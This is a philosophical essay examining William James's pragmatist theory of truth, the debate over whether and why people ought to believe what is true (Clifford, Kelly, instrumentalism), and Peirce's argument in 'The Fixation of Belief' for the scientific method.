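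James could accept most of this. His lecture had required a theory to lead to "some sensible terminus or other that can be verified exactly", which is close to what Russell asked of science. In 1908 he added that by "practical" he had never meant the opposite of theoretical, and that after the need to breathe, the greatest human interest is consistency. But for Russell, a theory works scientifically when its consequences are all *true*, and a definition of truth that uses that word is circular. James tried to avoid this circularity by saying that facts simply exist and are neither true nor false. A true idea leads to a fact, as the idea of the man in the woods led him to the house. This removes only part of the circularity, because the man must also recognize the house, and he could mistake a barn for it in the dark.

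James also had an answer to Moore's example of the belief that James exists. The psychologist G. F. Stout had complained that pragmatists could believe in another man's headache only because the belief was useful to them. James answered in 1908 that we find it satisfactory to believe in the other man's real headache, and that a pragmatist who describes the case has included a real headache in it. "There can be no truth if there is nothing to be true about," he wrote. So if James had never existed, the belief in him would have been false. This meets the objection by conceding Moore's point that the truth of a belief about James requires that James exist, as well as good results.

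If the house is there and the idea leads to it, the man's relief seems to be a result of having a true idea and no part of its truth. James replied that critics who drop such satisfactions keep only the bare word "agreement" and cannot say what it means. He had a point, because part of an idea's leading somewhere is that a person expects something and then finds it. But the only satisfaction this requires is the fulfilment of the expectation, as Dewey had already said with his example of the man who drinks poison to test whether it is poison. James reported that D. S. Miller and C. A. Strong, who had supported an earlier version of the theory, had each told him privately that they found the new one inadequate.

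Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, wrote that pragmatists judge a belief true by its effects, whereas he judged an empirical belief true by its causes. His criterion fits the case of the slow watch, since the actual time did not cause the man's belief about it. But an example from Russell's earlier book counts against the criterion. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with a B because he wrongly thinks the late Prime Minister was Balfour. Russell said that this belief was true but was not knowledge. Since the belief was true despite having the wrong sort of cause, causes alone do not seem to determine whether a belief is true any more than effects do.

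### The regress

On the usefulness account, to say it is true that bad air causes the fever is to say that believing it is useful. We can then ask whether it is true that this belief is useful. By the same account, that is true if it is useful to believe that the belief is useful. We can ask the same question about this new claim, and so on without end.

An endless series is not always a fault. A correspondence theorist who says that a belief agrees with how things are must grant that this statement also agrees with how things are, and so on, but nobody has to reach the end of the series before believing anything. The series would be vicious if James had offered usefulness as a test that a belief must pass before anyone may accept it, because a villager could then never start. In 1908 James denied offering any such test. He was saying what truth is, and had not undertaken to "provide a warrant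 for it" or to tell people when they could be sure of having it. The villagers can therefore count the fevers without first completing the series.

But the usefulness account faces a worse problem, which this answer does not address. Suppose a woman in the village once trusted an amulet to keep the fever away, and so slept beside the marsh and ruined her health. She has since thrown the amulet away, but she likes to think that trusting it did her good, because this spares her the regret. Since that belief is useful to her now, the usefulness account makes it true, although trusting the amulet in fact only harmed her.

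To avoid this result, a pragmatist has to say that the amulet's effect on the woman depends on what happened to her, not on what it now suits her to think. James's remark that realities "are not true, they *are*" commits him to saying so. But then at least statements about what is useful are true for some reason other than their usefulness, and there is no good reason to limit this to statements of that kind. If the facts determine whether the amulet was useful, they can also determine whether mosquitoes carry malaria.

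James discussed a related objection as the fifth misunderstanding of pragmatism on his list. A correspondent had written that anyone who tells an audience that pragmatism is the truth about truth expects them all to accept it, yet the doctrine leaves each of them free to accept whatever works for him. James saw no contradiction. He found the theory satisfactory, believed it and hoped to convert others, and he held that it would be objectively true if the reality it described was there. In a note he admitted that pragmatists cannot warrant that their theory is really true. They can only believe it and propose it to others, who may test it by its consequences. Any philosopher could reasonably say the same. The reply works because James again made the theory's truth depend on a reality and not just on his own satisfaction.

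### Definition and criterion

Some have tried to defend James by distinguishing a definition of truth, which states what truth is, from a criterion, which is a way to tell which beliefs are true. Donaldson reports Denis Phillips's proposal that James accepted correspondence as the definition, found it unenlightening, and looked for a criterion. Usefulness might then be a good but fallible sign of truth, as smoke is of fire, and the useful falsehoods would not count against James's account.

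Usefulness is not an especially good sign of truth, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Russell's observation that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. To learn whether the bad-air belief is useful on the whole, the villagers would have to weigh the fevers they have avoided against the labour of carrying water uphill, for every family and for as long as the village lasts. They could learn a good deal about whether the belief is true by trying out a few nets for one summer.

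James rejected the defence that pragmatism explains only how people arrive at truth and not what truth is, listing it as the sixth misunderstanding of his view. He replied that pragmatism does both, just as someone who tells you how to get to the railway station implicitly tells you what the station is. The analogy is poor, because a traveller can follow the directions without learning that trains stop there, and the same directions would lead to any other building on the site. James gave a better argument a few lines later. He wrote that when people say an idea points to a reality or agrees with it, all they mean is the experiences that lead from one to the other. A person can know what it is for a path to lead to a house without knowing whether the path in front of him does, so James could consistently define truth while declining to certify particular beliefs as true.

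Early critics objected that a criterion of truth is incomplete without a definition, since we cannot look for signs of truth until we know what truth is. The philosopher Susan Haack (1976), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that pragmatists would have found a dichotomy between the two "entirely unacceptable". Under the pragmatic maxim, explaining what a word means also gives a way to test whether it applies. Peirce, for example, explained "hard" in terms of what happens when we try to scratch a thing, which is also how we find out whether it is hard. So a critic who demands a definition separate from any possible test has already rejected the pragmatists' theory of meaning.

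Haack seems right about what the pragmatists thought, but it does not follow that one formula can be both a criterion, which people must be able to apply, and a definition, which must get every case right. Villagers can easily apply "It has worked so far", but it gives the wrong answer about bad air. "It would survive all further experience" gives the right answer, but nobody can apply it in full. Cheryl Misak, who defends a view of this kind, concedes that we are never in a position to judge whether a belief is true in this sense. Trying to scratch a stone gives good evidence of whether it is hard, but no comparable test settles whether a belief will meet every future challenge.

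### The seven of diamonds

The hardest of Moore's cases for James to answer concerns verification, not usefulness. After a hand of whist, some careless players disagree about whether one of them held the seven of diamonds. None of them can remember, and somebody has since destroyed the pack. Either the player had the card or he did not, so one of the two ideas is true, but probably nobody will ever be able to verify it. Moore thought that historians deal with many such ideas. The shepherd who died beside the marsh is another example.

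Donaldson quotes a dialogue from *The Meaning of Truth* in which James discusses such a case. A critic asks whether there is any truth about events in the planet's remote history if nobody will ever know it. James's pragmatist replies that only one sort of account of such an event can ever be true, and that the nature of the event has already determined which. So one of the whist players is right. But James reached this sensible answer by making the truth depend on the event alone. He could add that the true idea would lead anyone able to return to the table back to the card, but what that person would find there depends on who held the card.

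Donaldson uses James's metaphysics to try to show that the survival account covers the answer after all. James held that the world consists of "pure experience", including experiences that belong to nobody, such as those that make up a rock on a lifeless planet. On Donaldson's interpretation, inquiry aims at the best possible system for organizing all such facts, including those that no one ever observes. The truth about the seven of diamonds therefore belongs to the ideal system, even though no player will get that far. This is ingenious and probably faithful to James, but it requires us to believe in experiences that nobody has. Donaldson does not expect philosophers today to find the theory attractive.

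Without the metaphysics, James is left with something close to a correspondence theory. A belief is true if things are as it represents them, and in ordinary cases we can explain what this involves by describing how the belief leads us to its object. James would have had to drop the claim that the only quality true ideas have in common is that they "pay", but not much else, since he accepted the dictionary definition at the start of his lecture and called himself an "epistemological realist" in 1908. He could then tell the villagers that they are wrong about the air, and they could not defend their belief by citing the fevers it had prevented.

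## Why ought anyone to believe what is true?

A villager beside the marsh believes that bad air causes the fever. A visitor has evidence of the real cause, but the villager's house is dry and his children are well, so he would rather not listen. James can tell him that his belief is false, but the villager may still want to know why he ought to give it up. James's critics held that people ought to believe what is true whatever they want, and they thought that a philosopher who explains truth by its benefits must miss this obligation.

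### Taylor and Rickert

Near the end of *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, James cited two of his opponents' definitions of truth. One defined truth as the system of propositions that have "an unconditional claim to be recognized as valid", and the other as a name for the judgements that we have an imperative duty to make. James's notes attribute the first to an article by the British philosopher A. E. Taylor in the *Philosophical Review*, and the second to *The Object of Knowledge*, a book by the German philosopher Heinrich Rickert first published in 1892.

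Both are odd as definitions, but the thought behind them is reasonable. Someone who counts eleven dots on the back of a playing card that has twelve has made a mistake, even if he never looks at the card again. It is natural to say that he ought to have believed there were twelve. If the only reason to believe truths were that they are useful, he would have had no reason to believe this one. As James reported the rationalists' view, a truth's claim on our belief comes before anyone's motives, and would hold even if neither man nor God ever discovered that truth.

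Rickert reached his version by asking what a judgement adds to an idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heinrich Rickert* (2013), he compared the judgement "This paper is white" with the question "Is this paper white?", which has the same content. The judgement adds only a yes, and a person who says yes takes a stand, as in approving of something. Rickert thought that anyone who takes such a stand must be responding to a requirement. He concluded that when we judge correctly, we know an "ought" that does not depend on us, not a reality that our thoughts copy.

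Rickert also saw a weakness in this argument. When the evidence is clear, we feel that we have to say yes, but he admitted that nobody could infer an independent ought from this feeling without already assuming one. In works published after James's lecture, he added a second argument, which began from the truth of propositions instead of from acts of judging. It led him to put the value of truth first and to call the command to recognise that value a "secondary and even misleading addition". So one of the two philosophers James had chosen to represent the duty to believe came to think that the duty was not fundamental, though the villager could still ask what the value of truth has to do with him.

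### Truth, health and wealth

James granted that both definitions were true, but he thought them trivial until somebody explained the words "claim" and "duty". He took these words to sum up the practical reasons why it is good to think truly. We live among things that can do us great good or great harm, and true ideas let us predict which. The benefits of true ideas are "the sole why of our duty to follow them". Truth therefore imposes the same kind of ought as health and wealth do. When a doctor tells a patient that he ought to sleep more, she means that he will fall ill if he doesn't, not that sleep has a claim on him.

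This ought is conditional, and James also explained why it seems unconditional. False beliefs do so much harm in the long run, and true ones so much good, that people learn to call truth good and falsehood bad without giving the reasons. James objected to this shorthand only when rationalists used it to deny that the reasons mattered. He compared them to a man he had read about who admired beauty in the abstract but had no enthusiasm for fine buildings, paintings or flowers.

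Philosophers can accept all this about the benefits of truth, and so give James's answer to the villager, while rejecting his definition of truth. *On the Meaning of Truth* (1908), which opposes the pragmatists, agrees that truth has practical value and adds that philosophers had always said so when accused of idle speculation. It objects that describing how people get truth does not explain what truth is. Someone who infers from the lines on Mars that the planet has inhabitants is right or wrong before anybody checks.

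The comparison with health has the awkward consequence that people may trade truth for other things. A miner may accept damaged lungs to feed his family, and nobody thinks this shows he is confused about health. Similarly, a dying woman might believe that her son is safe at sea when he has in fact drowned. She has two days to live, and the truth would bring her only grief. On James's account, it is hard to see why she ought to believe that he is dead. Many people would accept this and keep the news from her. James can still say that her belief is mistaken, because he held that a belief is false if the reality it concerns is missing. He cannot say that every mistaken belief is one that somebody ought not to have, but that seems a small loss.

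### Which truths, and for whose sake?

James also argued that nobody could act on an unconditional duty to recognise truths. There are endlessly many, so a person would still have to decide which to acknowledge and when. He thought it would be absurd to require someone to keep repeating that twice two is four, or to think night and day about his faults because he really has them. If someone asks James the time and he replies that he lives at 95 Irving Street, his answer may be true, but he has no duty to give it, and a false address would be just as useful. James concluded that our obligation to acknowledge truth is "tremendously conditioned".

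This rules out a duty to recite every truth or dwell on it, but Taylor may not have meant such a duty. A duty can be unconditional and still arise only on certain occasions. The duty to keep promises, for example, binds people whatever they want, but only once they have made a promise. A rationalist could similarly hold that whoever takes up a question ought to believe the true answer to it. James came close to agreeing when he wrote that, if a truth and a falsehood both bear on the matter in hand, the truth "must always be preferred". His theory does not support the word "always", because a relevant falsehood can be more useful than the truth. In Moore's example, a man believes his slow watch and so misses a train that crashes. James could answer that such luck rarely lasts, but that would show only that the truth should usually be preferred.

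In his last argument, James said he could not understand how people could be obliged to agree with reality for no reason. He imagined being the only thing in the world and asked what more he could claim. Perhaps a mind might come into being and copy him. He could picture the copying, but he could not see what good it would do him or the mind, since the rationalists had ruled out any further consequences as a motive. He compared this to an Irishman whose admirers carried him to a banquet in a sedan chair with no bottom, and who said that but for the honour he might as well have walked.

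The joke is a weak objection to James's opponents. On Taylor's definition, the claim belongs to propositions, and Rickert had abandoned the idea that truth is founded on agreement with reality, as James acknowledged in a note. Neither of them had to suppose that reality wants to be copied. James was assuming that every claim is made by somebody who wants something. He had defended this assumption in an essay sixteen years before *Pragmatism* appeared. In the same essay he answered a question that the lecture left open, namely why anyone ought to do what pays.

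### Claims and obligations

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James distinguished three questions about ethics: where our moral ideas came from, what words such as "good" and "obligation" mean, and how to rank goods that conflict. He complained that most disputants think ethics is settled once they have answered the first. Critics who raise the normative objection accuse pragmatists of the same mistake that James warned against.

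To answer the second question, James imagined a world and added to it a little at a time. In a world of only matter, no state of things is better than another, because nothing wants anything. If we add one creature with feelings, whatever it feels to be good is good. James thought it absurd to ask whether this creature's moral judgements are true, since truth "supposes a standard outside of the thinker". Once there is a second creature, the two may want incompatible things. James called it a superstition, or at best a provisional abstraction, to believe in the moral order we are tempted to imagine above them both, which would settle which should give way. In his view there is an obligation wherever some creature makes a demand, and nowhere else. He challenged his readers to prove that even the slightest demand of the weakest creature ought not to be satisfied. The only proof he could imagine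 was another creature's opposite demand.

On this theory, the duty to seek the truth is less selfish than the word "pays" suggests, because the benefit need not go to the believer. Some neighbours of the villager who would rather not listen have sick children, and if the visitor is right, mosquitoes are breeding in the villager's rain barrel. His neighbours want him to find out, and by James's principle their demand obliges him even though he doesn't care. His duty still depends on his neighbours' interest in the truth.

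This also helps with a worry Ruth Anna Putnam raises in *William James and Moral Objectivity*. She points out that people who give in to temptation tend to tell themselves that what they failed to do was not really their duty. To resist serious temptation, they need norms that are more than their own feelings. If the villager's duty to listen depended only on his own advantage, he could easily persuade himself that he was better off not knowing, but his neighbours' demands remain whatever he tells himself.

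The difficulty is in the step from "somebody demands this" to "this ought to be done". James's challenge puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts this step, but contains no argument for it. Suppose one of the neighbours is spiteful and wants the villager to catch the fever. James has to say that this wish creates some obligation to let the villager fall ill, although the villager's wish to stay well outweighs it. Most people would say the spiteful wish creates no obligation.

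James's principle can also be taken in two ways. If "obligation" means only that someone is making a demand, he has described what creatures want, and the villager can ask why he should do anything about it. Or he may mean that demands deserve to be met. The essay supports this second reading, since James asked whether even the slightest demand ought not to be satisfied "for its own sole sake". On that reading he had a normative ground for his conditional oughts, contrary to the objection. But this ground is itself an ought that depends on no further aim, which weakens his later complaint that he could make no sense of unconditional claims. He could still say that his kind of ought, unlike the rationalists', always involves a creature who will be disappointed if it is not met.

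### Clifford's shipowner

In practice, people can follow the instruction to believe what is true only by believing what the evidence supports. W. K. Clifford condemned believing on insufficient evidence in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). The essay begins with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt whether it is safe. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders, until he sincerely believes that the ship is sound. He watches it leave without worry, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

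Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed his ship was safe, but Clifford argued that he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford then changed the story so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He thought the owner just as guilty in this version, though nobody would ever find out. The owner's belief is now true, and it has saved him the cost of an overhaul. He has broken neither a rule to believe what is true nor a rule to believe what benefits him, so Clifford's verdict requires a rule about evidence.

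Clifford's rule looks unconditional, since he said that it applied to everyone, always and everywhere, but much of his defence concerns consequences. He argued that our beliefs guide actions that affect other people, and that each time we believe something for poor reasons, we weaken our habit of testing things. A society that lost this habit, he thought, would sink back into savagery. James could accept all of this. On his theory, the emigrants' demand to arrive alive outweighs the owner's wish to save money. The owner's way of forming beliefs also endangers the next shipload, even if this one gets across. James and Clifford disagreed about whether the rule has exceptions.

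### The right to believe

The exceptions James wanted were mainly religious. In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", the title essay of *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, he set out when people may believe without sufficient evidence. Slater, in *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, connects this lecture with a practical argument for faith that he finds even in the 1891 essay. He finds it there alongside an account of morality that does not depend on God.

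James held that people may let their feelings decide between two beliefs when the choice meets four conditions. It must be live, meaning that both beliefs have some appeal for the person. It must be forced, meaning that he cannot avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because he can stay at home. The choice must also be momentous, like an invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. Finally, evidence must be unable to settle it. The shipowner's choice does not meet these conditions, because a shipwright could have inspected the hull. The villagers' choice does not either, since they can hang up a net.

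James's main argument was that Clifford had treated two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, as one. A person who believed nothing would avoid every error but miss every truth. James thought that we could not determine from evidence how much risk of error to accept for the chance of a truth, and that Clifford was simply more afraid of being fooled than other people were. He compared Clifford to a general who wants his soldiers to avoid battle in case one of them gets hurt.

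This shows that "follow the evidence" is incomplete until we decide how much evidence is enough. A bolder person might reasonably believe on less evidence than Clifford would. But James wanted to defend belief where the evidence favours neither side, and there a believer is as likely to be wrong as right. Being willing to risk error gives him no reason to choose one belief over the other. He has to choose by his feelings, and James had not shown that they are any guide to which belief is true.

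James had a better argument for beliefs that help make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects the others to stay in their seats if he resists. If every passenger believed that the rest would rise with him, they would all rise, and the robbery would fail. A rule against holding this belief without evidence would prevent the evidence from ever appearing. The argument also works for friendships, which often begin when one person trusts another to like him. It doesn't show that anyone may believe in God, because God's existence doesn't depend on our belief. James suggested that evidence of God might come only to those who first went halfway to meet it, but that is a reason to pray and see what happens, which a person can do while still in doubt.

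Chauncey Wright, a mathematician and an older member of the Harvard discussion club, had objected to this side of James's thinking two decades earlier. In 1875 James reviewed *The Unseen Universe*, in which two physicists argued that science left room for immortality. James wrote that anyone whose conduct or peace of mind depended on trusting in such an unseen world had a duty to trust in it. Wright told him that we have no duty to believe what comforts us, and that our only duty concerning belief is to attend to the evidence. According to one of Wright's letters, James withdrew the word "duty" and said he had meant only that it was foolish not to believe something if believing it would make one happier. By 1907 James was saying that he should have called his lecture a defence of the right to believe.

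Wright's protest also applies to James's later account of truth. If the duty to seek truth is only part of a general duty to do what pays, then a person has a duty to believe a comforting falsehood whenever it is more useful than the truth. James had retracted a similar claim in 1875, but it follows from the premises of his 1907 lecture. He could reply that false beliefs do more harm than good in the long run, but the dying woman will not live long enough for her false belief to harm her.

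Treating comfort as a reason to believe is also strange. Suppose an uncle promises the villager a cow if he keeps believing that bad air causes the fever. The villager now has a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to avoid the visitor, but he has learned nothing about the fever. Thomas Kelly, in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002), asks whether the expected consequences of holding a belief can affect whether it is rational to hold it, and looks closely at people who try to control what they believe. James had noticed part of the difficulty in "The Will to Believe", where he admitted that a man with two dollars in his pocket cannot decide to believe that he has a hundred.

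### Evidence that serves no aim

Some philosophers now try to keep James's idea that reasons for belief depend on our aims, but they count only cognitive aims, such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. The American philosopher W. V. Quine took a view of this sort when he called the theory of how we ought to form beliefs a branch of engineering. A person who wants the truth about the fever ought to count cases, just as an engineer who wants a bridge to stand ought to use sound steel. The uncle's cow and the comfort of a belief don't help anyone find the truth, so on this view they are not reasons to believe.

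In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), Kelly attacked the instrumentalist view that epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality in which the ends are cognitive goals. A course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), explains his terms. People show epistemic rationality when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and do not believe what it makes improbable. They show instrumental rationality when they take the means to their ends.

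Kelly objected that people have no goals about many subjects on which they have evidence. He did not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but good evidence that Russell was would still give him a strong reason to believe it. A man who plans to see a film may even prefer not to know how it ends. If a friend who has seen it blurts out the ending, he still has an excellent reason to believe it. People can therefore have reasons to believe something even when they do not care about the subject or would rather not know.

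The same is true of James's address, 95 Irving Street. The man who asked James the time had no use for the address, and James had no duty to give it. But once the man has heard it, he has a reason to believe that James lives there. James asked which truths are worth acknowledging and seeking, and he was right that this depends on what people need. Kelly asks what a person should believe once he has evidence, and James's examples do not settle that.

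One reply, that everybody aims to believe truths on every subject, is implausible, and the film-goer is a clear exception. A better reply extends James's point about storing extra truths to habits. A person who ignored evidence whenever a subject bored him would soon miss something that mattered, so the habit of following evidence everywhere is useful. This explains why the film-goer should want to be someone who believes reliable friends, but not quite why he has a reason to believe this friend tonight, when doing so gains him nothing.

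Instrumentalists may instead appeal to the aims of a group. The villager may have no interest in fevers, but the village needs members who accept good evidence and pass it on, and on this view his reasons come from the village's aims as well as his own. This answers the objection about indifferent individuals, but the same objection will arise if a whole village prefers not to know. Instrumentalists may also distinguish what a rule requires from what gives it authority. "Stop at a red light" does not mention anyone's aims and applies even at an empty crossroads, but drivers have the rule because they want to avoid collisions. "Believe what the evidence supports" might likewise apply to every subject and still get its authority from human needs. Kelly will ask whether the driver at the empty crossroads has any reason to stop other than the risk of being caught by the police.

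A more direct answer is that Kelly's examples show less than they seem to. In 2018 the philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argued that evidence generally permits beliefs but does not oblige anyone to have them. On this view, the film-goer may believe what his friend told him about the ending, and he would be wrong to believe in a different one, but he breaks no rule if he manages to put the matter out of his mind. "He has a reason to believe it" can also mean only that he has evidence for it. If Kelly's examples establish only that, an instrumentalist can agree, because the friend's remark makes that ending probable whatever the film-goer wants. To refute the instrumentalist, Kelly needs the further claim that the film-goer ought to believe it. Kelly's *Online Papers* lists a later defence of his argument against criticisms by the philosopher Adam Leite.

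Christopher Cowie gave instrumentalists an argument of their own in 2014. Believing in line with the evidence is nearly always useful. If evidence also has an authority independent of usefulness, it is a remarkable coincidence that the beliefs it supports are so regularly the useful ones. Opponents can explain why following the evidence is useful, since evidence points to truths and truths help people get what they want. But this does not explain why the useful policy should also have independent authority. Instrumentalists have no coincidence to explain, because on their view the authority comes from the usefulness.

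They do have to accept that the film-goer violates no duty if he declines to believe his friend. This is easier to accept once we separate it from whether he is right. If he tells himself that the detective survives, and the detective dies, he has got the ending wrong, and his friend can say so without first proving that he was obliged to get it right.

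## Can facts about how doubt is settled show how it ought to be settled?

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce tried to recommend a way of forming beliefs without assuming that anyone cares about truth. He claimed that inquiry aims only to settle opinion, compared four ways of settling it, and argued that three fail. If he is right, anyone who wants to be rid of a doubt ought to use the fourth, which is science. This ought is conditional on wanting to be rid of doubt, but everyone who has ever been in doubt has had that aim.

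Peirce set the aim so low because he thought only something that affects the mind, such as the discomfort of doubt, can move a person to think. A fact that nobody knows cannot do this. He drew some sensible conclusions about proof. Writing a question down does not start an inquiry unless somebody really doubts the answer. A proof can begin from any premises that nobody in fact doubts, even if someone could doubt them. Once everyone is convinced, there is no point in arguing further.

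### Tenacity, authority and what is agreeable to reason

A person who follows the method of tenacity picks an answer he likes, repeats it to himself and avoids whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce granted that this method brings peace of mind and sometimes does no harm. If death is the end, a man who feels certain of heaven will never find out that he was wrong. If someone can keep this up all his life, Peirce wrote, "I do not see what can be said against his doing so," because calling him irrational would only mean that his method is not ours.

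Peirce objected that tenacity does not work. The tenacious man meets people who disagree with him, and "in some saner moment" it occurs to him that their opinions are as good as his own. Peirce attributed this to a "social impulse" that people could not suppress without endangering the species. His whole case against tenacity rests on this psychological claim, which is doubtful as a generalisation, because many people meet disagreement and conclude that the others are foolish. Even if everyone has the impulse, it explains only why the man's confidence will weaken, not why it should. The word "saner" implies that it should, but Peirce had just declined to call the man irrational.

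Since people influence one another, the problem becomes how to fix beliefs for a whole community. In the method of authority, a state or church does this by teaching approved doctrines to the young, keeping people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise, and terrifying dissenters into silence. Peirce rated this method far above tenacity and thought that perhaps none was better for most of mankind. He said it fails because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. A few people notice that other nations and ages have believed different things, and that they themselves would have believed the same if they had grown up there. They see no reason to rate their own views higher, so they begin to doubt.

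This argument involves reasons as well as psychology, since a person who learns that he holds a belief only because of where he was born may have a good reason to doubt it. Kappner, in *Why Should We Adopt the Scientific Method?*, distinguishes two strands in Peirce: an account of processes that cause doubt, and an account of thinking people who come to understand their ends and means better. The second strand is more persuasive, but it needs more than the aim of ending doubt, because someone with only that aim would do well to avoid reading about other nations.

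In the third method, which Peirce called the *a priori* method, people talk freely, without force, and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound harmonious chords, while Kepler preferred to fit the spheres to the regular solids. Peirce compared this method to the development of taste, which follows fashion, and said that metaphysicians had never reached any fixed agreement. He imagined a man who consults only his conscience and concludes that polygamy is wrong. The man then learns that Hindus, whose culture is as high as his own, resist Christianity chiefly because they think Christians treat women immorally, and he realises that his own sentiment may be an accident of his upbringing.

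Peirce expected his reader to feel real doubt about any belief "determined by any circumstance extraneous to the facts". But he claimed this only of "some people", who already want their beliefs to depend on the facts.

### Why Peirce expected science to last

Such people need a method that lets something outside human thinking determine what they believe. Scientists assume that there are real things, independent of our opinions, which affect our senses according to regular laws. Anyone who has enough experience of these things, and reasons enough about it, should then reach the same conclusion as everyone else. Peirce saw that he could not use the method to prove the assumption it rests on, so he gave four reasons for not doubting that assumption. Unlike the other methods, science does not lead the people who practise it to doubt it. Anyone troubled by two conflicting propositions already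 half admits that there is something for one of them to fit. Everybody uses science about a great many things. Finally, science has had "the most wonderful triumphs in the way of settling opinion."

Most of these reasons concern what people happen to doubt or practise. The reason about conflicting propositions is more fundamental, because it is hard to see why two opposed answers would trouble someone who did not think at least one of them was wrong.

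Peirce also pointed out that science is the only method with a right and a wrong way to follow it. A tenacious man meets the standard of tenacity by doing whatever he thinks necessary to protect his belief, but a scientist can follow rules that further investigation would show to be wrong. In drafts from 1872–73, collected as *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*, Peirce had written that investigation "will not fix one answer to a question as well as another". A censor can fix any answer he likes. This difference is real, and Peirce could state it without any psychology, but it is a merit of science only to someone who cares which answer he ends up with.

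### The hermit and the censor

Peirce himself noted an exception to his argument, writing that people will influence each other's opinions "unless we make ourselves hermits". If one of the villagers by the marsh moves to a hut on the hill, still believing that bad air causes the fever, and never speaks to anyone again, his opinion stays settled until he dies.

Or suppose the village council uses the method of authority effectively. It burns any net that a pedlar brings and teaches children that people who blame insects are mad. In an objection that Kappner reports, Misak points out that people discount the doubts of those they think incompetent. A community that follows a guru will judge competence by the guru's teaching, so disagreement from outside need not disturb it. If inquiry aims only at settled opinion, the hermit and the council have done as well as any scientist.

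Other methods may settle doubt better than science does. According to Aikin and Talisse, the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that Peirce could not consistently hold both that settling doubt is the sole aim of inquiry and that science is the superior method. Science does not bring the peace of mind that Peirce credited to tenacity, because scientists keep their opinions open to revision and look for doubts that a contented person would never have had.

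Peirce could reply that he meant permanent settlement, and that all censorship eventually fails. That may be true, but it gives the hermit no reason to change, because he needs his belief to last only for his lifetime. It gives the council a reason to improve its censorship. Peirce also moved too quickly from what starts an inquiry to what inquiry is for. Hunger makes people eat, but a drug that removed their hunger would not feed them. Similarly, doubt can start an inquiry without its removal being the inquiry's purpose.

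### Where truth comes into the argument

Near the end of the essay, Peirce told his reader to consider the comforts of the other three methods, and then that "he wishes his opinions to coincide with the fact". With this premise the argument is short and good. The hermit's method doesn't depend on what happens in the marsh, so he could reach the truth only by luck. But Peirce had earlier called the wish for a true opinion, and not merely a firm one, a fancy that "proves groundless". On this reading, he reintroduced truth as the aim without acknowledging it, and the failures of tenacity and authority add very little support for his conclusion.

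Misak tried to avoid this result by proposing that a genuine belief is, by its nature, sensitive to evidence. On this view, whatever brainwashing fixes in a person's head is not a belief, so only science settles beliefs. Kappner objects that this does not fit Peirce's own example of the Assassins, who died for a belief they had never tested. Kappner is right. If the hermit shuts his window every evening to keep out the marsh air, he believes the air is bad, however he came to believe it.

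A weaker version of Misak's idea survives this objection. Peirce called it a tautology that we think each of our beliefs true. A villager can hardly go on believing that the air causes the fever while admitting that the council would have made him believe it whatever the cause was. This is why a censor has to conceal his work, and why Peirce's friend described the newspaper's arguments as fallacies. The aim of settled belief therefore rules out beliefs whose holders see that they were fixed without regard to fact, but not those whose holders have managed not to notice, as the hermit may have.

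Peirce also argued, more practically, that it is best for us if our beliefs guide our actions so as to satisfy our desires, and that when we reflect on this, we reject beliefs formed in ways that seem unlikely to have that result. This is a good argument against a man who resolves to believe that fire will not burn him, but it does not help against one who expects to go to heaven.

### Logic as a normative science

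Peirce did not always regard logic as normative. Parker (2003), in *Reconstructing the Normative Sciences*, notes that in 1865 Peirce rejected as false the idea that logical laws are "normative". Parker takes him to have meant that they explain phenomena, as the laws of physics do, and do not recommend anything. By 1902 Peirce had changed his mind. In a draft of a logic book from that year, quoted by Hookway in *Normative Logic and Psychology*, he wrote that logic determines "how we ought to think in order to think what is true" and denied that it is the science of how we do think. He now openly makes truth the aim, and he does not mention a social impulse in his argument.

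Peirce also thought that logicians must not base their principles on psychology. In *On the Logical Conception of Mind*, a memoir he proposed to the Carnegie Institution in 1902, he complained that they had made logic depend on the science that most needs it. An example from his 1877 essay shows the problem. Someone sees a spinning copper disk stop quickly between the poles of a magnet and infers that every copper disk will do the same. Suppose we doubt whether such inferences are any good, and a psychologist tries to settle the matter by studying how people reason. She tests forty people and draws a conclusion about people in general. Her inference is of the same kind as the one we doubted, so her argument is circular.

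Peirce had attacked Dewey's logic for describing thought without judging it. In a 1905 letter to Dewey, he named mathematics, phenomenology and ethics as three sciences that logicians may safely use. Mathematics, for him, is the practice of drawing necessary conclusions, and mathematicians can see that a proof holds without first having a theory of proof. Phenomenology describes what is common to everything people experience or could experience, so it does not depend on special experiments. Ethics studies what aims people should pursue.

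But a logician who uses mathematical reasoning to establish the principles of reasoning may also seem to be arguing in a circle. Peirce replied in his Carnegie application that if a method removes all doubt, "nothing better can be demanded." This sounds like his 1877 essay, and a censor could defend censorship in the same words. The difference is that someone who follows a proof relies on its steps, and does not offer her own freedom from doubt as evidence that they are sound. Peirce condemned a similar appeal to feeling when he called the German practice of defining good reasoning by a feeling of logicality "simply disastrous to science".

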